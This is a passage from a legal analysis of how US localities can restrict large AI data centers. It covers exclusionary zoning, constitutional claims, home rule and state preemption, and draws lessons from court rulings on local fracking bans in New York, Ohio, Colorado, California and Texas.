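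This leaves open whether capping the size of data centers counts as excluding a use, which is the question that matters most for frontier compute. Suppose a township allows data centers of up to 25 MW. A developer could argue that a 1,000 MW campus is a different use, which the township has excluded. The township would answer that the use is "data center" and that the cap limits its size, like a height limit. The township's reading seems more natural, but a cap so low that nobody would build under it could look like a disguised ban.

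### Michigan and Saline Township

Michigan's Zoning Enabling Act bars a local government from totally prohibiting a land use if there is a demonstrated need for it in that community or the surrounding area, unless the use is unlawful or no appropriate location exists. The developer therefore has to prove both a total prohibition and a need. A township can reply that its code already allows data centers somewhere, that the need is for computing in general and other places can meet it, or that it has no suitable site.

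The central issue is "need." A data center in Michigan can serve customers anywhere in the country, so a developer can point to enormous demand for computing, while opponents can argue that nothing requires the campus to be in their township. If the developer wins, the court can forbid the municipality to interfere with the specific use that the developer has shown to be reasonable, under *Schwartz v. City of Flint* (1986), but it does not normally rewrite the zoning map.

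The best-known Michigan dispute settled before a court ruled on the merits. Related Digital, a data center developer, wanted to rezone about 575 acres of farmland in Saline Township, a community of roughly 2,300 people near Ann Arbor. The township board voted 4–1 against the rezoning in September 2025. Related and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was practicing exclusionary zoning. By October the board had agreed to settle, and a consent judgment (a settlement that a court adopts as its own order) allowed the project to proceed.

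In return, Related accepted conditions on the site's design and operation, including a cooling system that recirculates its water. It also promised about $14 million: $8 million for area fire departments, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund. That comes to around $6,000 per resident. At the end of October, OpenAI, Oracle and Related announced that the site would be part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. The local utility's contracts for the site cover about 1.4 GW.

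Saline Township refused to rezone land for the kind of data center campus that matters for frontier AI, but its refusal lasted about a month. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the township had broken the law. The township had some reasonable arguments, since refusing to rezone one farm is not obviously a ban on data centers throughout the township. But if the code permitted them nowhere else, the refusal could have had that effect, and the board would have had to risk a trial to get a ruling.

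### Claims under the federal Constitution

Developers have also gone to federal court. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes suits across the country in which companies accuse cities and counties of aiming moratoria at their projects. These claims are usually weaker than a good claim under state law.

**Due process.** The Fourteenth Amendment forbids state and local governments to take away property without due process of law. A developer can claim that officials used an unfair procedure or made an arbitrary decision, but for either claim it normally has to show that it had a property interest. Hoping for an approval is not enough. In *EJS Properties v. City of Toledo* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, Michigan and Tennessee held that a developer had no property interest in a rezoning that the city council was free to refuse. A developer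 has a stronger claim if the code required officials to approve its plan.

A developer failed to meet this requirement in Tennessee in October 2026. A federal judge dismissed its challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the complaint was inconsistent about the type of property interest the company claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer may sue again. It should carry little weight as precedent on whether moratoria are lawful.

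A pending case in Gibraltar, Michigan, may be a better test of this point. According to the city's fact sheet, the zoning allowed a data center, and the developer Raeden and the landowner Cal Realty say they applied before the council voted for a moratorium on March 9. Planet Detroit reports that they sued on August 17, arguing that the city had unfairly singled out their project. An application alone would not protect them under Michigan's vesting rule, which may help explain why they turned to federal law. Raeden's contract to buy the land depends on approval, so its property interest may be weaker than Cal Realty's.

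**Equal protection.** A developer must usually show that the locality treated it differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so. A town can treat a data center differently from a warehouse because the data center uses far more electricity or has noisier cooling units. The court does not judge how well the town weighed these concerns.

Monroe Township, New Jersey, is fighting a lawsuit by Hexa Builders over a proposed data center. In 2025 the township allowed data centers on a site where Hexa planned warehouses. Hexa says it applied to turn one of the warehouses into a data center two weeks before the township banned data centers. The township called the application incomplete, and Hexa sued (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The township moved the case to federal court and in July asked for permission to seek its dismissal. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck,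 a New Jersey law firm, the township argues that Hexa cannot name a similar business that was treated better, and that Hexa's own complaint includes rational grounds for regulating data centers separately.

Hexa's 20 counts also include a free speech claim that the ban restricts important electronic communications, which Janoski (2026) calls a novel argument in *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds*. The township replies that it has regulated a physical building, regardless of the messages that pass through it. The township is probably right. If the First Amendment protected every building that handles information, it would be hard to zone a telephone exchange or a printing plant. Hexa may have a stronger claim that it applied before the rules changed. New Jersey protects such applications, but the state supreme court held in *Dunbar Homes v. Zoning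 Board of Adjustment of Franklin Township* (2018) that an application must include the required documents to qualify. The case could therefore depend on whether Hexa's application included them all.

**Takings.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. A rule that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is normally a taking under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). For lesser losses, courts weigh the economic impact, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). If a county refuses to rezone farmland for a data center, the owner can still farm it and has lost a potential gain, even if approval would have raised the land's price tenfold.

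Moratoria are hard to challenge as takings. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that two moratoria lasting 32 months in total were not automatically a taking. A court can still find a taking under the *Penn Central* test, and a series of extensions with no sign of new rules would be harder to defend than a single six-month pause. Developers can bring these claims directly in federal court because *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) removed the requirement to sue for compensation in state court first.

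Courts defer to local officials in these cases partly because zoning decisions involve competing interests, and voters can hold elected boards responsible for balancing them. Almost every refusal also costs some landowner money, so a demanding constitutional test would have federal judges reviewing disputes over fences and parking. In one exception, *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that a Texas city could not require a special permit for a home for people with intellectual disabilities, because the requirement rested on irrational prejudice. A company that wants to build a gigawatt campus will find it difficult to show that it faced similar prejudice.

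### What a lawsuit costs a small township

A township may be unable to afford a lawsuit even if it has a good defense. Lordstown had to hire outside counsel within days of Bristolville's suit and faced a deadline that Friday, according to The Vindicator's *Lordstown hires legal counsel for lawsuit by data center developers* (2025). A full case can require experts on noise, water and property values as well as lawyers, and appeals may add years.

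These costs burden a small township much more than a developer. If each side spends $1 million, that is about 0.03 percent of the budget for a $3.6 billion project, but it could be a year's revenue for the township. The developer can also threaten much larger losses. Hexa is seeking more than $300 million from Monroe, and a company that wins a federal civil rights claim can usually recover its lawyers' fees too. Insurance may pay for some of the defense, but policies differ, and an insurer may prefer to settle.

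A developer can sue a township a second time. In September 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled in *Sheetz, Inc. v. Centerville* that a gas station's developers could bring another case against a city that had thwarted their plans. A developer with a large legal budget can make good use of such a rule.

These pressures distort the public record of who wins. Officials who expect to lose, or who cannot pay for a long lawsuit, tend to settle early or approve the project before anyone sues, which sets no precedent. Court rulings therefore come disproportionately from places that could afford to continue, so Lordstown's victory probably makes local governments look stronger than they are.

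Delay can still help a town. Bristolville lost its lawsuit after almost a year, and by then the village had a moratorium in force through the end of 2026. A developer with customers waiting and a place in the queue for electricity may decide to build elsewhere before a court rules, or offer the township better terms, as Related did in Saline.

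## Home rule and the tests for when state law overrides local law

Even if a court upholds a town's refusal to permit a data center, the state legislature may pass a statute forbidding that refusal. Whether the statute overrides the town's decision depends on where the town's power comes from and how far the state constitution protects that power.

### Dillon's rule and the two meanings of home rule

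Under Dillon's rule, named after the nineteenth-century Iowa judge John Forrest Dillon, a local government has only the powers that the state grants it and those the grant clearly implies. If it is doubtful whether a locality has a power, courts that follow the rule decide that it does not. In 1961, for example, Rhode Island's supreme court struck down a Providence ordinance that required hot water in homes, because the state had authorized the city only to set minimum standards for the condition of buildings.

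Home rule reverses the presumption, so a city may act unless state law stops it. *Reorienting Home Rule* (Diller, 2017) counts 42 states with some form of it. In most of these states, a city can require employers to offer paid sick leave without a statute that allows it to.

The difference between home rule and Dillon's rule matters less for zoning, because all 50 states authorize zoning by statute. Virginia follows Dillon's rule, yet its counties can refuse to rezone land for a data center. The rule mainly makes unusual restrictions more vulnerable to legal challenge. A statute that lets a county regulate the use and size of buildings plainly covers a limit on floor area. It less clearly covers a limit on electrical demand, so a developer could argue that the county has no power to adopt one.

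Home rule can also mean immunity, or protection against the legislature overriding a city's actions. Most states give cities a lot of power to act but very little immunity. Alaska's constitution, for instance, gives home rule cities all legislative powers "not prohibited by law or by charter", so the legislature can take a power back by prohibiting its use. Baker and Rodriguez (2009) note that immunity has always been controversial and that most states disavow it.

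Diller finds that about 15 states give cities some immunity from state override, but it mostly covers a city's form of government and its own employees. Courts reason that the size of a city council matters little to people elsewhere in the state. That reasoning is harder to apply to a data center campus that draws 1,000 MW from a shared grid. Only a few states extend immunity to the regulation of private conduct, which includes zoning.

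Georgia is an exception, and an important one because one of the five largest AI campuses is near Atlanta. Its supreme court held in *Johnston v. Hicks* (1969) that the legislature could not override counties' planning and zoning laws. The state's 1983 constitution gives the zoning power directly to counties and cities and lets the legislature set procedures for using it. A statute forbidding data center bans would be hard to describe as a procedure, so Georgia's localities may have an unusually good defense against one.

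### No federal right against the state

The U.S. Supreme Court set the federal baseline in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907). A Pennsylvania law let neighboring cities merge if a majority of their combined voters approved. Pittsburgh, with at least 350,000 people, used it to absorb Allegheny, which had about 150,000. Most of Allegheny's voters opposed the merger, but Pittsburgh's voters outnumbered them. Allegheny taxpayers argued that the merger broke an implied contract about what their taxes would pay for and took their property without due process.

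The Court rejected both arguments. It described cities as political subdivisions that the state creates for its own convenience. A state may withdraw their powers, redraw their boundaries, or "repeal the charter, and destroy the corporation", with or without the residents' consent. Later decisions added limits that protect individual rights. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the Court held that Alabama could not redraw a city's boundaries to exclude nearly all its Black voters. But a town that objects only to losing its zoning power has no federal claim.

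Under *Hunter*, the legislature must still obey the state constitution, so any immunity a town has against its state must come from that constitution.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

State courts find preemption of local law in three main ways.

**Express preemption** occurs when a statute explicitly displaces local law. Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) quotes an Illinois bill that would stop home rule cities from regulating how companies process personal data. The bill is, in its own words, "a denial and limitation of home rule powers". Illinois drafters use this language because the state constitution requires the legislature to be specific when it limits home rule. The legislature can reserve a subject to the state with an ordinary majority, but it generally needs three-fifths of each house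 to take away a power that the state does not exercise itself.

**Field preemption** occurs when the state regulates a subject so thoroughly that a court infers it has taken over the whole subject. A local rule on that subject is then invalid even if it contradicts no particular state rule. In *Albany Area Builders Association v. Town of Guilderland* (1989), New York's highest court struck down a town's fee on developers for road improvements because state law already set out in detail how towns raise and spend money on roads. The outcome depends heavily on how broadly the court defines the field. A field defined as "data centers" may include zoning, but one defined as "electricity supply" probably does not.

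**Conflict preemption** occurs when state and local rules clash. Under the narrow test, state law overrides an ordinance if a person cannot obey both, or if the ordinance forbids what the statute permits. A stricter local rule often passes this test. For example, if a state limits generator noise to 65 decibels and a city limits it to 55, an operator who stays at 55 obeys both. Under the broad test, state law overrides an ordinance that frustrates the statute's purpose, which gives judges much more room to strike it down. Wisconsin uses both tests. According to the Wisconsin Legislature (2023), a state law overrides an ordinance that logically conflicts with it, and the state's courts also reject ordinances that defeat a statute's purpose or violate its spirit.

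### New York's distinction between operations and location

New York courts distinguish between laws that regulate how an industry operates and laws that regulate where it may locate. In *Frew Run Gravel Products v. Town of Carroll* (1987), a company wanted to open a gravel mine in a district where the town's zoning did not allow one. The state mining law expressly superseded local laws relating to the mining industry, but the state's highest court upheld the zoning because the statute dealt with how companies mine and the zoning dealt with land use.

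The same court went further in *Gernatt Asphalt Products v. Town of Sardinia* (1996) and let a town prohibit new mines throughout its territory. It later applied this reasoning to gas drilling. A state statute that sets noise and water standards for data centers would therefore probably leave a New York town free to exclude them, even if the statute expressly displaced local rules on how they operate.

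### Ohio's test for a general law

Ohio's constitution has protected home rule since 1912. It lets municipalities adopt police regulations, meaning rules for public health, safety and welfare, as long as they do not conflict with the state's "general laws". In *Canton v. State* (2002), the Supreme Court of Ohio had to decide what makes a law general.

The city of Canton had long banned mobile homes as dwellings, and in 1998 it extended the ban to manufactured homes. That year the legislature required localities to allow permanently sited manufactured homes in areas zoned for single-family houses. The law exempted private deed restrictions, so a developer could still keep such homes out of a new subdivision.

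A state law prevails over an Ohio ordinance if the two conflict, the ordinance is a police regulation, and the state law is general. Both sides in *Canton* agreed on the first two points. The court set out four requirements for a general law and held that the statute failed them all:

| A general law must | Why the manufactured home law failed |
|---|---|
| Be part of a statewide and comprehensive enactment | Ohio had no statewide zoning scheme and no comprehensive plan for regulating manufactured homes |
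| Apply to all parts of the state alike | Newer suburbs could opt out through deed restrictions, so the law mainly affected older cities |
| Set police, sanitary or similar rules, and not merely grant or limit a municipality's power to set them | The exception defeated the goal of affordable housing, which left only a limit on cities |
| Prescribe a rule of conduct for citizens generally | It applied to municipal lawmakers |

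The court added that a law limiting localities' ability to zone "strikes at the heart of municipal home rule". This makes *Canton* a useful precedent for an Ohio city that wants to keep its data center ban.

But a legislature can satisfy the test if it regulates the subject itself. In *Canton*, the court contrasted the manufactured home law with Ohio's hazardous waste law, which it had upheld in 1982 as part of a comprehensive state scheme. The state's oil and gas law also met the test in a drilling case. In 2013, however, an appeals court held that a law barring local limits on trans fats failed the test because it was not part of a comprehensive approach to food safety. Legislators had put that law in a budget bill to block a Cleveland ordinance.

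Ohio's home rule clause covers only cities and villages. Counties and townships zone under a statute that the legislature can amend. *Canton* could help Trenton or Lordstown, but a developer can avoid it by building on farmland in a rural township.

In a dispute over flavored tobacco, the state has asked the court to abandon the test. In December 2022, two days after Columbus passed a tobacco ordinance, legislators amended a bill to prohibit all local tobacco regulation and passed it the same day (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025). The governor vetoed it, but a similar ban became law in 2024, and 21 cities are challenging it. The State of Ohio (2026) argued in its brief to the supreme court that a law is general if it operates uniformly across the state. The City of Columbus (2026) and its allies replied that the tobacco law only limits what cities may enact, which *Canton* does not allow.

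Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Justices Mixed on Cities' Flavored Tobacco Regulation Power* (2026) reports that several justices pushed back against the state's proposed definition at the June 9 argument. That definition would remove most of Ohio cities' protection, because a one-sentence ban on local data center limits would count as uniform if it applied statewide.

### Colorado's division of state and local concerns

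Colorado's courts sort subjects into matters of local, state and mixed concern. A home rule city's ordinance prevails over state law on a local matter. On a mixed matter, both laws can apply, but the state's prevails if they conflict. On a state matter, the city generally needs the state's permission to regulate.

The state supreme court considers which level of government has traditionally regulated the subject, whether the local rule affects people outside the city, and whether the state needs uniform rules. Zoning is generally a local matter, but the court makes exceptions where it sees a statewide concern, as it did with a local fracking ban in 2016.

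Because courts weigh effects on outsiders, local bans could become harder to defend as a local matter the more they limit frontier compute. The legal scholar Laurie Reynolds, whose work Diller discusses, observes that courts consider what would happen if many cities passed the same ordinance. If one ban merely sends a developer to the next county, the city can argue that the ban has little effect outside its borders. If a hundred bans reduced the supply of computing, the state could cite that reduction as proof of a statewide concern.

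Reynolds thinks courts should drop this factor because judges use it to hide their own political views of an ordinance. Michelle Anderson would keep it but require proof of a significant effect outside the city. Her approach would somewhat help a city with a data center ban, since the state would need evidence about power supply or investment. Localities have often used zoning to exclude low-income housing and leave their neighbors to provide it, which is a good reason not to make zoning completely immune from state override.

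### A 25 MW limit under three kinds of state law

Suppose that a local government prohibits any data center with a total electrical demand above 25 MW. These are the likely results, leaving aside exclusionary zoning and any project with a vested right:

| Who adopts the limit | No data center statute | Statute silent on zoning | Statute forbids local limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| County under Dillon's rule | Stands if the zoning statute covers limits on power | Less certain | Falls |
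| Typical home rule city | Stands | Probably stands | Falls |
| New York town | Stands | Stands | Falls if the statute clearly covers location |
| Colorado home rule city | Stands | Probably stands | Probably falls |
| Ohio city or village | Stands | Probably stands | Depends on what else the statute contains |

If the state has no data center statute, the developer cannot claim express preemption and must look for a conflict with other state law. Its best argument may be that the state already regulates electricity through a utility commission and that a local cap on demand intrudes on that field. The city would answer that it is regulating what may be built within its borders and leaving the utility's rates and service alone. The city would be safer if it defined large data centers as a separate land use and excluded that use, with the 25 MW figure only in the definition. State air permits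 do not help the developer much, because they authorize only emissions.

**A statute silent on zoning.** Now suppose that the state requires data centers to report their water use, limits generator noise and offers a sales tax exemption. The developer can argue that the state has taken over regulation of data centers, or that a local ban undermines a state policy of attracting them. The first argument is weak if the statute covers only a few aspects of data centers. The second is stronger, especially if attracting data centers is a stated purpose of the statute, but a tax break for an industry does not normally give it a right to build in every town.

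A state license would be more likely to override the ordinance. If the statute provides that a licensed data center "may operate" at a given site, a city that prohibits it there is forbidding what the state permits. In Ohio, that could establish a conflict, and the court would then ask whether the licensing statute is a general law.

In most states, a statute that forbids local limits overrides any ordinance its wording covers. A city that caps data centers' electrical capacity could argue that a ban on "unreasonable" local restrictions doesn't cover its ordinance, but it would have no such argument against a ban on any local limit on electrical capacity. A Colorado city could still claim that zoning is a local matter, though a shared power grid makes that claim difficult.

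In Ohio, a state law that only forbids municipalities to limit data centers should fail under *Canton*, because it regulates only cities. A full siting law would have a much better chance of surviving. It could require every large data center to get a state permit, set statewide standards for noise and water, and include the ban on local limits as part of that scheme.

### Home rule against a determined legislature

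Home rule gives little protection against a legislature determined to override local limits. The American Planning Association's *State Limits on Local Zoning* (2026) counts 27 states that limit local zoning of large renewable energy facilities, including 21 that preempt it for facilities above a certain power capacity. A data center law could easily use the same kind of threshold, although the association had found only one state with such a law by July.

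Some state constitutions make it harder to override local law. Diller counts about 16 states that require some or all preemptive laws to be general or uniform. This mostly stops a legislature from singling out one town to allow one data center campus. In 2004, the Kansas Supreme Court let a local government opt out of a state ban on Sunday liquor sales because the law did not apply uniformly to all cities. A legislature can usually fix this by rewriting the law to apply uniformly, but then it also has to override towns whose representatives might not have objected to a law aimed elsewhere.

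Under Ohio's test, the state has to regulate data centers before it can stop cities from doing so. That takes more work than passing a one-line prohibition and may give opponents a chance to bargain for stricter standards. Litigation also takes time. The state supreme court did not hear argument on Ohio's 2024 tobacco law until June 2026. Two years of uncertainty could matter to a company choosing a site for its next training cluster, even if the state eventually wins.

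## What the fracking disputes decided

Courts have rarely had to decide so far whether state law overrides a local ban on data centers, but since 2014 they have decided several similar disputes about oil and gas. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces fluid and sand into rock at high pressure, opening cracks through which oil and gas can flow to a well. When drillers brought it to places with little or no history of drilling, many towns tried to ban it through zoning to protect their air, water and rural character.

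### Two New York towns that banned drilling

Dryden is a rural town in central New York above the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing formation under several states. Norse Energy's predecessors began leasing land there in 2006. Town officials thought their zoning already prohibited drilling, since it excluded every use it did not list, but in August 2011 the town board voted unanimously to make the ban explicit. Middlefield, a town of farms and tourism that includes part of Cooperstown, commissioned a study of fracking's likely effects and then adopted a similar ban. Norse and a company with gas leases in Middlefield sued.

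Both companies relied on a 1981 clause in the state's oil and gas law that supersedes local laws "relating to the regulation of" the industry, with exceptions for roads and property taxes. They argued that New York needed a uniform energy policy and could not leave the matter to 932 towns.

In *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden*, the state's highest court ruled for the towns in June 2014, by five votes to two according to the National Law Review. Judge Graffeo applied the court's earlier distinction between how an industry operates and where it may locate. The state's environmental department regulated matters such as the casing, spacing and plugging of wells, so the clause displaced local rules on those subjects but not zoning. Graffeo also compared the clause with state laws on hazardous waste sites, group homes and casinos. Unlike the oil and gas law, those laws refer explicitly to local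 zoning or land use rules, and they usually give communities something in return, such as a requirement that the state consider local effects.

The companies also cited the law's goal of preventing waste. Graffeo replied that waste here means inefficient drilling, and that a town does not waste gas by banning drilling.

Judge Eugene Pigott dissented. He argued that a zoning ordinance divides a town into districts and sets the uses for each, but these towns had banned a whole industry everywhere, including the storage of drilling equipment, and so were regulating it "under the pretext of zoning."

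The majority agreed that the legislature could take away the towns' power, though *Municipalities Have Power to Zone Out Fracking* (Sterk 2014) read the decision as suggesting that this would require explicit language. The legislature never tried, and in December 2014 Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban on high-volume fracking, mainly on health grounds. The legislature wrote the ban into law in 2020. The state's environmental commissioner had cited local prohibitions as one reason drilling would bring smaller economic benefits than expected, so local refusals seem to have made a statewide ban somewhat easier. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for people who hope that county data center bans will lead to broader limits.

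### An Ohio city that wanted its own drilling permit

Munroe Falls, a small city near Akron, regulated drilling but did not ban it. When Beck Energy began drilling there in 2011 with a state permit, the city ordered it to stop because Beck had not complied with five local ordinances. One required a zoning certificate for any construction or excavation. The other four applied only to drilling and required a separate city approval, an $800 fee, a $2,000 deposit and a public hearing.

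Ohio's legislature rewrote the state's drilling law in 2004 to make regulation uniform. The law gives a division of the state's natural resources department "sole and exclusive authority" over the permitting, location and spacing of wells.

In February 2015 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Beck Energy. Justice French (2015), in *State ex rel. Morrison v. Beck Energy Corp*, found that the drilling law was a general law under the *Canton* test. The city's only objection was that the law did not operate uniformly, because only eastern Ohio has enough oil and gas to be worth drilling for. French answered that the law imposed the same obligations on anyone who wanted to drill, wherever they were. She also found that state and local law conflicted, because the state had licensed the well, subject to 67 conditions on matters from waste disposal to tree trimming, while the city prohibited it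 until Beck met local requirements as well.

Only two justices joined French's opinion. Terrence O'Donnell supplied the fourth vote but wrote separately, because he thought the city had lost on the narrower ground that it had set up a second permit system just for drilling. In his view, the court had not decided whether a city could use ordinary zoning to keep wells out of residential districts. He pointed out that "location" is a technical term in oil and gas law for a well's position relative to the underground pool and to other wells. Sharon Kennedy, now the chief justice, joined both his opinion and French's. The three dissenters thought that local zoning and state drilling rules could coexist.

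Five of the seven justices signed opinions that left room for ordinary zoning, even though the statute expressly gave the state sole authority over location. Their opinions are a useful precedent for Ohio cities with data center limits, although most of those justices have since left the court.

*Local Initiative Power is Limited by the Home Rule Amendment*, a law firm's client alert, describes a March 2016 appeals court decision against Broadview Heights, a city whose charter prohibited new wells. The court applied *Morrison* and found that the ban directly conflicted with state law. Because the ban covered the entire city, the decision did not settle whether a city can confine wells to certain districts.

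### Bans on methods in Colorado and California

Longmont, Colorado, had two sets of restrictions on oil and gas, and only the milder one survived. City regulations kept most new drilling sites out of residential areas. The state and the industry sued over them but dropped the case in October 2014 and agreed never to challenge those rules again, according to the City of Longmont's *Colorado Supreme Court Overturns Longmont's Fracking Restrictions*. In the fall of 2012, voters had added a stricter measure to the city charter, banning fracking and the disposal of its waste. The Colorado Oil and Gas Association sued over the ban, and the state's oil and gas commission joined the suit.

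In *City of Longmont v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016), the Colorado Supreme Court struck down Longmont's charter ban on fracking. The court found no express or implied preemption, because the state's oil and gas law left room for local land use rules. It therefore had to decide whether fracking was a local matter and, if not, whether the ban conflicted with state law.

The justices gave two main reasons why the state had an interest. Underground pools of oil and gas can extend past city limits, so a ban in one city could distort drilling across a whole pool, waste some of the gas and shift royalties from some owners to others. Other cities might also copy Longmont until their bans amounted to a statewide ban. Cities had an interest too, because they have traditionally controlled land use, so the court concluded that fracking was a matter of mixed state and local concern.

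Under the court's test, the ban conflicted with state law only if it would "materially impede or destroy a state interest." The state's law aimed to let each pool produce at its maximum efficient rate, within limits that protected health and the environment, and the commission had issued detailed rules on fracking. A driller who followed all of those rules still could not frack in Longmont. The court reached this conclusion by comparing the text of the state and local rules, and held that it didn't matter whether the ban had actually stopped production in the city.

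Citizens' groups argued that the ban protected their inalienable rights under the state constitution, including the right to safety. The court replied that this reasoning would prevent the state from preempting almost any local law. It also distinguished *Robinson Township*, a Pennsylvania decision in favor of local control, because that case rested on an environmental rights amendment that Colorado lacks.

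On the same day, the court struck down a five-year moratorium on fracking in Fort Collins, in an opinion by Justice Gabriel (2016). It left open whether a much shorter moratorium would be lawful. Both decisions were unanimous (Federalist Society, *Colorado Supreme Court Strikes Down Local Fracking Bans*, 2016).

Longmont's ban still lasted about three and a half years. The trial judge had found it invalid in 2014 but suspended the order during the appeal. Opponents of a data center could gain a lot from a similar suspension, because three and a half years is a long time in AI development.

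California's leading case also concerned a ballot measure, Measure Z, which 56 percent of Monterey County voters approved in 2016. Outside the cities, it banned fracking, the underground injection and open storage of oil field wastewater, and all new wells. Chevron, other oil producers, owners of royalty interests and a local elementary school district sued. No company in the county was using fracking or planning to, so the courts dealt only with the other two bans.

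The county agreed not to enforce Measure Z during the lawsuit. After losing at trial, it abandoned its appeal and left a citizens' group, Protect Monterey County, to defend the measure. Trenton's residents fear that their city will give up too.

In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. County of Monterey* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled 7–0 for the oil companies. Justice Jenkins relied on a provision the legislature added in 1961, which requires the state's oil and gas supervisor to let operators use all methods that, in the supervisor's opinion, are suitable for increasing production. Measure Z prohibited some of those methods, so the county had made a decision that belonged to the supervisor.

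Protect Monterey County argued that operators could obey both laws by not using the banned methods. Jenkins rejected this because a company can almost always avoid a conflict by giving up the activity, so under that reasoning no contradictory local law would ever be struck down. The group also argued that the ban on new wells regulated only their location. But the measure defined wells to include those that inject steam or wastewater to keep an existing field productive, so the court treated this part as a ban on methods too. It took no position on whether a county could prohibit oil production through proper zoning.

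### Denton and the legislatures

No court issued a final ruling on the fracking ban in Denton, Texas, a university city with more than 270 gas wells. About 59 percent of the city's voters approved the ban on November 4, 2014. An industry group and the state's General Land Office, which manages public land and minerals, sued the next day. While the lawsuits were pending, the legislature passed House Bill 40 by large majorities. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on May 18, 2015, and Denton's council repealed the ban in June.

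HB 40 expressly preempts local regulation of oil and gas operations. A city can still regulate activity above ground, such as traffic, noise and lighting, and can require reasonable setbacks. But its rules must be commercially reasonable and must not effectively prohibit drilling by a reasonably prudent operator, so cities can no longer refuse a well site altogether. A rule that has been in force for at least five years while drilling continued counts as commercially reasonable unless someone proves otherwise.

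Colorado's legislature instead gave local governments more control over oil and gas. *Senate Bill 19-181*, which Governor Jared Polis signed in April 2019, lets them regulate the surface impacts of drilling "in a reasonable manner" to protect health, safety and the environment. The Berthoud Surveyor's *Governor Polis signs sweeping oil and gas regulation bill* reported that this included the location of wells. The bill also changed the state commission's mission from fostering oil and gas development to regulating it, which removed much of the state interest that the court had relied on in 2016.

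The bill did not clearly allow bans. According to the law firm Steptoe & Johnson, legislators narrowed an earlier version that would have let localities regulate "oil and gas development" generally, and limited protective measures to what is necessary and reasonable. Boulder County (2019) announced on the day of the signing that it would fully use its new authority. But when supporters of Longmont's ban tried to revive it, a county judge ruled in 2020 that the ban remained invalid.

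California's legislature reacted even faster, passing AB 3233 in 2024, a year after the *Chevron* decision. The law allows local governments to limit or prohibit oil and gas operations, including particular methods.

In November 2026, Colorado voters rejected Amendment 82, which would have created a constitutional right to buy and sell natural gas for cooking and heating. It would have blocked state and local bans on gas appliances, such as Denver's restrictions in some new buildings, but it did not concern drilling. With 86 percent of the votes counted, 53.5 percent were against it, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Colorado voters reject 'right to natural gas' in state constitution* (2026). It needed 55 percent in favor to pass (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Had it passed, home rule would not have protected a city's gas appliance ban. A similar constitutional right to build data centers would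 give the industry a stronger defense against local limits than most statutes could.

### Why some local rules survived

The severity of a local rule does not explain which municipalities won. Dryden and Middlefield won even though they banned an entire industry, while Munroe Falls lost after requiring only a fee, a deposit and a hearing.

| State | State law on local power | Local rule | Result |
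|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Supersedes local laws on the "regulation" of the industry | No drilling in the town | Towns won, 5–2 |
| Ohio | Gives the state sole authority over permits and location | City permit, fee, deposit and hearing | City lost, 4–3 |
| Colorado | Leaves room for local land use rules | No fracking in the city | City lost unanimously |
| California | Lets a state official decide which methods are suitable | No wastewater injection or new wells | County lost, 7–0 |
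| Texas | Expressly preempts most local rules, from 2015 | No fracking in the city | Legislature acted before a final ruling |

Statutory wording explains much of the difference. New York's clause covered the regulation of an industry, and the court declined to extend it to zoning. Ohio's law specifically gave the state authority over the location of wells. But O'Donnell and the dissenters noted that Ohio's legislature had explicitly mentioned local zoning in other laws meant to override it, such as those on hazardous waste and casinos. A legislature that wants to override local data center bans is therefore more likely to succeed if its statute mentions zoning.

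A comprehensive state program also weakened local governments' cases, but mostly when the state law aimed to promote production, because a total ban is much harder to reconcile with such a law than with one that regulates the industry. New York's drilling rules were detailed too, but the legislature had amended the law's purpose in 1978 to "regulate" oil and gas development rather than "foster, encourage and promote" it. Colorado's law in 2016 still aimed for efficient production, and California's aimed to increase the amount of oil recovered.

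The age of a statute mattered less. New York's court noted that its clause long predated the debate over fracking, which made the clause harder to read as a decision about local fracking bans. But California's provision was even older, dating from 1961, and it defeated a 2016 measure. Any legislature that passes a data center statute now will do so during a public fight over local bans, so judges may well read broad language in the statute as aimed at those bans, and silence as a choice to leave them in place.

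Local governments also did better when they regulated land instead of techniques. Longmont's limits on drilling in residential areas outlasted its ban on fracking. The same distinction would affect data centers. A county that excludes large ones from farmland is regulating land use. Banning on-site gas turbines or a particular cooling method would be closer to Measure Z, especially if the ban applied to a campus that was already operating.

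In most of these states, later state action displaced the court ruling or made it matter less. Colorado's legislature restored some local power three years after *Longmont*, and California's did so one year after *Chevron*. New York's towns won just before the state made their bans largely unnecessary. Of the four court rulings, only Ohio's still determines who has authority. A county that wins a preemption case over a data center should therefore expect the developer to take the dispute to the legislature, and a county that loses can do the same.

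### From gas wells to data centers

Unless the legislature has intervened, local governments should have a stronger legal position against data centers than they had against fracking, mainly because gas lies in a fixed place and a data center can go almost anywhere with enough power. The Colorado court's argument for uniform rules rested largely on geology. If Longmont blocked drilling above its part of a pool, it could raise costs for well operators outside the city and leave gas in the ground that they could not economically reach. A county that refuses a data center does not make resources under neighboring land harder to extract.

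Modern drilling weakens this contrast a little. JURIST's *Welcome New Changes for Regulating Colorado Oil and Gas Operations* (2019) points out that long horizontal wells give drillers considerable freedom in placing surface equipment. A driller can sometimes reach gas under a town from a site outside it. But that site usually has to be within a few miles of the gas, while a data center developer can choose another state.

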